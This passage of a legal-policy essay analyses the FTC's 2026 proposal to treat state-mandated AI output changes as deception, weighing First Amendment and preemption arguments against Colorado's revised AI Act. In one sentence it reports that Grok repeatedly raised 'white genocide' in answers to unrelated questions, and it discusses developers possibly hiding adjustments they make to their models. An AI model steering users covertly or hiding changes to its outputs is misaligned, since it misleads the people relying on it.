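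The narrow version of the FTC's argument fits Colorado's law poorly. The FTC's clearest example is a false answer to a factual question, but the revised Act is mainly about decision tools. For those tools, "accurate" usually means a good prediction, and the historical data may themselves be biased.

### Discrimination as conduct

The ACLU argues that the FTC has confused speech with conduct. Choosing whom to hire or lend to is conduct, and the Supreme Court has called such choices "illegal commercial activity" when they are discriminatory. On this view, a law against discrimination by a hiring tool does not compel a false statement, any more than a law against outdoor fires does.

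The ACLU also argues that civil-rights law can make AI systems more accurate. Its example is a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted men over women because the men searched for jobs more aggressively, a behavior unrelated to their qualifications. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* likewise disputes that removing bias makes a system less accurate. The hiring example suggests that correcting bias can improve predictions, but some corrections don't, so neither the FTC nor its critics can settle the question for every system in advance.

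The ACLU uses the FTC's own footnote to argue that if consumers don't expect an AI system to produce clearly unprotected content, they don't expect unlawful discrimination, which is also unprotected. A developer that prevents such discrimination would therefore be meeting their expectations. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, goes further and argues that ignoring state AI laws is more likely to deceive consumers than obeying them.

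The FTC can answer that its footnote covers only content that is "clearly and unequivocally" unprotected. Disparate impact is seldom that clear, because the employer may have a defence and the outcome is uncertain until a court decides. A cautious developer might therefore change lawful, accurate outputs as well as unlawful ones. This reply is fair, but it narrows the FTC's claim to companies that go beyond what the law requires and hide it.

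Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, asked the FTC to protect anti-discrimination work. A clear exemption would matter most to developers that test their models for bias and fix any they find. Under the proposal as written, these developers would have to guess which fixes need a prominent notice.

### Who decides what counts as ideology?

The broadest objection is constitutional. ICLE and the ACLU rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about what to show as protected expression and held that the government may not rebalance private speech to suit its own preferences. They argue that AI companies make similar choices when they select training data and set rules for a model's answers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees with the FTC that state AI laws raise free-speech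 problems but urges the agency to use Section 5 with restraint. The R Street Institute similarly shares the FTC's concern about state regulation but warns of a "Pandora's Box" of federal "algorithmic speech policing" (Purnell and Thierer, 2026, *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*).

Arnold & Porter's lawyers expect the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. ICLE accepts that the FTC may sue over false advertising. The dispute is over how the FTC would prove that an advertisement was false. If officials had to decide which of a chatbot's answers were ideologically distorted, they would be judging the speech itself. Internal documents showing that a developer had set an objective contrary to its marketing would be safer evidence, because officials could prove the mismatch without ruling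 on contested history or politics.

The FTC's choice of examples has made this defence harder. It names "historical injustices" and "so-called 'equity'", both associated with one side of American politics. Public Knowledge and its co-authors point to Grok, which for a time kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. They wrote that the FTC had never investigated xAI over such episodes, although hidden steering like this would fit the FTC's theory well.

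The constitutional objection is weaker for hiring tools. Under the ACLU's own distinction, if screening applicants is conduct, both the FTC and Colorado have more room to regulate it. A developer of such a tool would therefore do better to argue that it misled nobody than to raise the constitutional objection.

Requiring disclosure raises a separate First Amendment problem. Under the Supreme Court's *Zauderer* decision, the government can generally require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information". Public Knowledge and its co-authors argue that a company forced to announce that it puts ideology above accuracy would be confessing a belief. A note that "this version reduces the difference in recommendation rates between groups" looks much more factual, and might be enough for the employer in the hiring example.

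The three groups would rather companies publish their system prompts, which already exist and require no new declaration. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency of this kind. Publishing system prompts would help with chatbots but would do little for the employer, because a developer can change a hiring model's training data or scoring formula without writing a system prompt.

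## Since July 2026: can Section 5 override a state law?

The FTC devotes two sentences of its proposal to the question Trump asked. It concedes that the FTC Act "does not expressly preempt State law", but says state law is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with "a Federal regulatory scheme". It adds that Section 5 is meant to protect consumers, so any state law forcing AI companies to mislead their customers "obviously" conflicts with it. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF call this analysis "cursory" and complain that the FTC uses the word "obviously" in place of a legal argument.

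Taken literally, the second sentence is hard to dispute. Months earlier, Jung (2026) had accepted in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* that a state law requiring companies to deceive people would, in theory, conflict with Section 5. But the FTC does not identify a law that requires this, and Colorado's revised Act does not require companies to change an output or lie about one. The FTC went further in its press release. It wrote that Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models" and that "such a law" is preempted to the extent of any conflict, although a company can alter an output without deceiving anyone.

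Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, reads the proposal's wording as a retreat. He notes that the FTC avoids saying that the FTC Act preempts anything or that any existing state law actually conflicts with the Act. Moriarty is not a neutral reader, since he advised Lina Khan, the FTC's chair under Biden, but his description of the text is accurate.

### The natural-gas precedent

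The FTC relies mainly on *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision. Michigan had required natural-gas companies to get state approval before issuing long-term securities. The Court held that the Natural Gas Act left no room for this requirement, because Congress had already put the rates and facilities of interstate gas companies under federal control. ICLE objects that the Court relied on "a comprehensive scheme of federal regulation", and that the FTC Act sets up nothing comparable for consumer protection. The FTC mostly sues companies after they have made a misleading claim, and it does not license AI models or approve their prices.

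*Schneidewind* can still support the FTC's argument even though the case concerned gas. Judges routinely borrow general statements of preemption law from cases about other industries, and the FTC seems to cite *Schneidewind* partly for such a statement. But the general rule only requires a court to look for a conflict. The FTC still has to show that Section 5 creates one, and ICLE points out that the agency cites no directly applicable precedent.

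### State consumer law beside the FTC Act

The FTC would have to argue field preemption to rely on the Court's holding in *Schneidewind*, and the history of consumer law weighs against that argument. In *Kellogg v. Mattox* (1991), a federal court in Texas wrote that state laws on deceptive practices are valid unless they cannot coexist with federal law. The court added that the FTC had encouraged states to pass such laws because there was more misconduct than federal officials could handle. TechFreedom (2026) cited the case in a letter to the FTC on 10 March, the day before Trump's deadline.

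ICLE draws a parallel with antitrust. In *California v. ARC America* (1989), the Supreme Court let stand state laws that allowed indirect purchasers, such as people who buy a price-fixed product through a middleman, to recover damages that federal law generally denied them. A state can therefore impose liability that Congress chose not to impose, even when both regulate the same conduct.

The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) filed a joint comment on behalf of 21 attorneys general, including Colorado's Phil Weiser. They contrast Section 5 with the federal cigarette labeling law, in which Congress expressly barred states from adding health-based rules on cigarette advertising. They also write that state discrimination laws have applied to software for years without putting companies in the impossible position the FTC describes. These officials enforce the laws in question and have an interest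 in keeping them. But their point about existing software is a good one, because lenders' scoring tools had to comply with both discrimination law and Section 5 long before they were called AI.

### Can a company obey both laws?

The leading example of impossibility is *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011). Patients sued the makers of a generic stomach drug under state law, arguing that the label should have carried a stronger warning about a neurological disorder. Federal rules required a generic drug's label to match the brand-name label, so the manufacturers could not strengthen the warning on their own. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the patients' claims, even though the manufacturers could have asked the federal drug regulator for help.

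Two years earlier, in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court had reached the opposite result for a brand-name manufacturer. The manufacturer could add a stronger warning without waiting for permission, so it could comply with both state and federal law. The Court called impossibility "a demanding defense", a phrase the ACLU quotes against the FTC.

A developer that adjusts a hiring tool is in much the same position as the brand-name manufacturer. The FTC accepts that adequate disclosure can prevent deception, and a developer doesn't need approval to disclose. Sayyed, who supports parts of the proposal, argues that this concession defeats the FTC's preemption claim. A company violates Section 5 when its product doesn't match its description, and can fix the mismatch by changing the description. A developer could therefore adjust its tool to avoid liability in Colorado and tell its customers what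 it had done. Sayyed adds that this need not raise a compelled-speech problem, because the company can describe its aims voluntarily and in its own words.

The FTC could reply that an adequate notice is hard to write, particularly if it has to reach job applicants as well as the employer. That would make compliance more expensive, but not impossible. Complying with both laws would probably be impossible only if a state required an adjustment and also forbade the company to mention it. Colorado does nearly the opposite by requiring developers to document their systems' limitations and give notice of material updates. Zweifel-Keegan at the IAPP suggested in December 2025 that a prominent notice might reconcile the two laws even if a state mandated deceptive outputs.

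### Does state liability encourage secrecy?

The FTC could argue obstacle preemption instead, since preventing deception is plainly one of Section 5's purposes. Its best argument is that liability in Colorado gives developers a reason to adjust their tools, and that they may also have reasons to hide the adjustments. The FTC says a notice might put off customers who want the most accurate ranking. Disclosure could also help people who want to sue. Applicants from the disadvantaged group would learn that the developer had known about a gap, and applicants from the other group might claim that the adjustment discriminated against them. If many developers hid their adjustments, Colorado's law would lead to more deception even though it doesn't require any.

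This is plausible, but the same reasoning would threaten many ordinary laws. A higher state minimum wage might lead a restaurant to use cheaper ingredients than its menu promises. Section 5 does not override the minimum wage in that case, but the FTC can sue the restaurant over its misleading menu. It could likewise sue a developer that misled its customers in Colorado, because nothing in the revised Act restricts the FTC's powers or protects the developer from them.

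Courts have also become warier of arguments based on a statute's general purpose. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining against a claim that federal nuclear law displaced it. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that any preemptive purpose must be "sought in the text and structure of the statute at issue". Only two other justices joined his opinion, so it carries less weight than a majority opinion, though he was quoting an earlier decision of the Court. ICLE applies this approach to the FTC Act and finds that the FTC has pointed to nothing in the Act's text or structure that supports preemption. Congress's ban on deceptive practices does not extend to every state law that might make deception more tempting.

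The FTC would also have to overcome the presumption against preemption. In fields states have traditionally regulated, such as consumer protection, courts assume that federal law leaves state law in place unless Congress had a "clear and manifest purpose" to displace it. Jung argues that such a purpose is hard to find in Section 5 because Congress deliberately wrote it in general terms.

Moriarty reports that FTC chairman Ferguson, when he was Virginia's solicitor general, called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine". Colorado's lawyers would surely quote this, though a court wouldn't hold his old view against the agency.

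### A narrower reading

ICLE suggests that the FTC may have meant only that obeying state law is no defence to a federal deception charge. Sayyed recommends replacing the preemption passage with this narrower claim, which Public Knowledge and its co-authors don't dispute.

Suppose a developer secretly adjusts its hiring tool to avoid discrimination suits in Colorado but still advertises that the tool ranks candidates only by predicted performance. Under the narrower reading, both laws would remain in force, so the developer could not use Colorado's law as a defense in an FTC case or Section 5 as a defense in a Colorado discrimination suit.

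Companies that hoped for relief from state regulation would get none from this version and would face a new federal risk. Moriarty argues that this is the proposal's main effect, because the FTC has claimed broad power over implied promises without making a serious case for preemption. For example, if people reasonably expect a chatbot to recommend products without favouring paying advertisers, the same reasoning would require the company to meet that expectation or clearly disclose that it doesn't. A future commission with quite different politics could use the theory this way.

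How far the FTC could take this theory is uncertain. Moriarty notes that the agency refused to treat pure omissions as deceptive in *International Harvester*, its leading case on unfair practices, because doing so would expand the concept of deception "virtually without limits". The proposal relies on similarly broad implied claims.

### What a policy statement can do

Section 18 of the FTC Act distinguishes general statements of policy from rules that "define with specificity" which practices are unlawful. Public Knowledge and its co-authors argue from this distinction that the FTC may use a policy statement to announce how it intends to enforce Section 5, but not to create legal duties or cancel state laws. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges have had to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, though they may still find an agency's reasoning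 persuasive.

TechFreedom's March letter questioned whether the FTC had enough case law to summarise. The agency based its 1983 deception statement on decided cases, and TechFreedom says the same of its statements on unfairness (1980) and on advertisements disguised as other content (2015). TechFreedom counted thirteen AI consumer protection cases on the FTC's website, and none appeared to have been decided on the merits by a court, the commission or its administrative judge. A company's agreement to settle does not establish that the FTC's legal theory was right.

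The letter also quoted Ferguson, who as a commissioner in 2024 had objected to agencies that announce "de facto rules through an ostensibly nonbinding Policy Statement". TechFreedom mainly asked the FTC to take public comment first. The FTC did, and Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, commended it for doing so but opposed the proposal on First Amendment grounds.

The comment period could help the FTC a little in court. TechFreedom's letter cites a 2010 appeals court decision that gave considerable weight to FTC interpretations partly because the agency had consulted the public when it didn't have to. But in *Wyeth* the Supreme Court refused to defer to an agency's "mere assertion" that state law obstructed its goals. The FTC's two sentences on preemption would probably count as mere assertion too, unless the agency expands them in response to the comments.

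Jung argues that the FTC would need a formal rule. Making one under the Magnuson-Moss Act requires an advance notice, a proposal, more than one round of comments, an economic analysis and probably hearings on disputed facts. The FTC must also show that the deceptive practice is "prevalent", either from its own past orders or from evidence of a widespread pattern. The process usually takes about seven years, according to the IAPP article.

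The FTC would also have a problem with evidence. According to Sayyed, its main support for the idea that companies secretly train models to distort facts is a single news story about an Anthropic employee's remarks.

Jung slightly overstates the need for a rule. If a state law required deception, a court could find that it conflicts with Section 5 itself. A rule would still matter because Section 5 is so general that judges will rarely find such a conflict in its text.

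FTC rules have displaced state law before. The IAPP article gives the example of the Credit Practices Rule, which banned certain aggressive debt-collection tactics in the 1980s. Creditors sued because some state laws expressly allowed those tactics, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the rule in *American Financial Services Association v. FTC* (1985). The article attributes the result to the FTC's careful drafting, which limited the rule's effect to direct conflicts with state law.

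The decision shows that the attorneys general go too far if they mean that an agency can never preempt state law. It also helps the FTC because a creditor could have obeyed both laws by avoiding tactics that the states merely permitted. But the FTC had adopted a specific rule to override state laws that gave borrowers less protection, and Colorado would argue that its law gives people more protection.

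The theory might fail even if the FTC issued a formal rule. If the rule required developers to disclose their adjustments, they could comply with both it and Colorado's law. To create a conflict, the FTC would have to forbid the adjustments even when customers knew about them, and it is hard to see how a practice that customers understand could deceive them.

### Congress and the case for one standard

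The ACLU calls the proposal "a thinly veiled attempt to preempt state law", and EPIC says it circumvents the legislative process. Both charges are more persuasive because two attempts to pass a moratorium on state AI laws had already failed in Congress. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws from a larger bill. Seventeen Republican governors had opposed the moratorium. Supporters then tried and failed to put one into a defence bill. Trump signed his order in December 2025, and the FTC released its proposal on 1 July 2026, exactly one year after the Senate vote.

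These failures do not settle whether Section 5 can override a state law. If Section 5 had already displaced some state laws, a failed bill in 2025 would not have revived them. The moratorium was also far broader than the FTC's theory, which would reach only laws that make companies deceive people. But the votes show that the administration lacked the support to pass broad preemption in Congress, which helps explain why it turned to an old consumer-protection statute.

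The administration's case for a single national standard is stronger than its case for finding one in Section 5. The FTC wants "national regulatory clarity and certainty" and warns that some states could in effect impose their rules on the rest of the country. A company that sells one model nationwide may well find it cheaper to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere than to build fifty versions, and small companies can least afford the legal work. ICLE, which criticizes the FTC's legal argument, agrees that uniform federal policies may protect consumers and competition better than differing state laws. State legislators introduced around 1,400 AI bills in the first half of 2026, according to EPIC.

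EPIC replies that most such bills are narrow and that more than 80% of those introduced do not pass. It also argues that states learn from each other's experiments, and that Congress can too. Neither side's policy argument shows what Congress meant when it banned deceptive practices in 1938.

Even if the FTC won, nearly all state AI laws would survive, so its theory would not produce a national standard. EPIC's examples of state AI legislation include bills on sexual deepfakes, digital impersonation and chatbots that might harm children. Few of these could plausibly require a company to deceive its customers.

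Even without legal force, the proposal could influence companies and legislators. EPIC fears that the threat of an FTC case will discourage companies from following state law. The IAPP article had raised a similar concern about Trump's order, which lobbyists and executives could cite as a sign that the legal risks around AI were receding. A company that ignored Colorado's law for this reason would be taking a considerable risk, because the state's courts would not have to accept the FTC's view.

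### The position in December 2026

The Federal Register still listed the FTC's statement as a proposal on 31 August 2026, a month after comments closed. As of early December, the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version, and no court appears to have ruled on the theory. The lawsuit over Colorado's original Act is unlikely to produce such a ruling soon, because xAI did not raise the FTC Act in its complaint.

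Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI legislation when EPIC filed its comment on 31 July. The White House had published a national policy framework on 20 March, but a framework from the President's staff cannot displace state law, and neither could the December order. When Colorado's revised Act takes effect in January, the April court order, rather than the FTC's proposal, will limit what Weiser can enforce.
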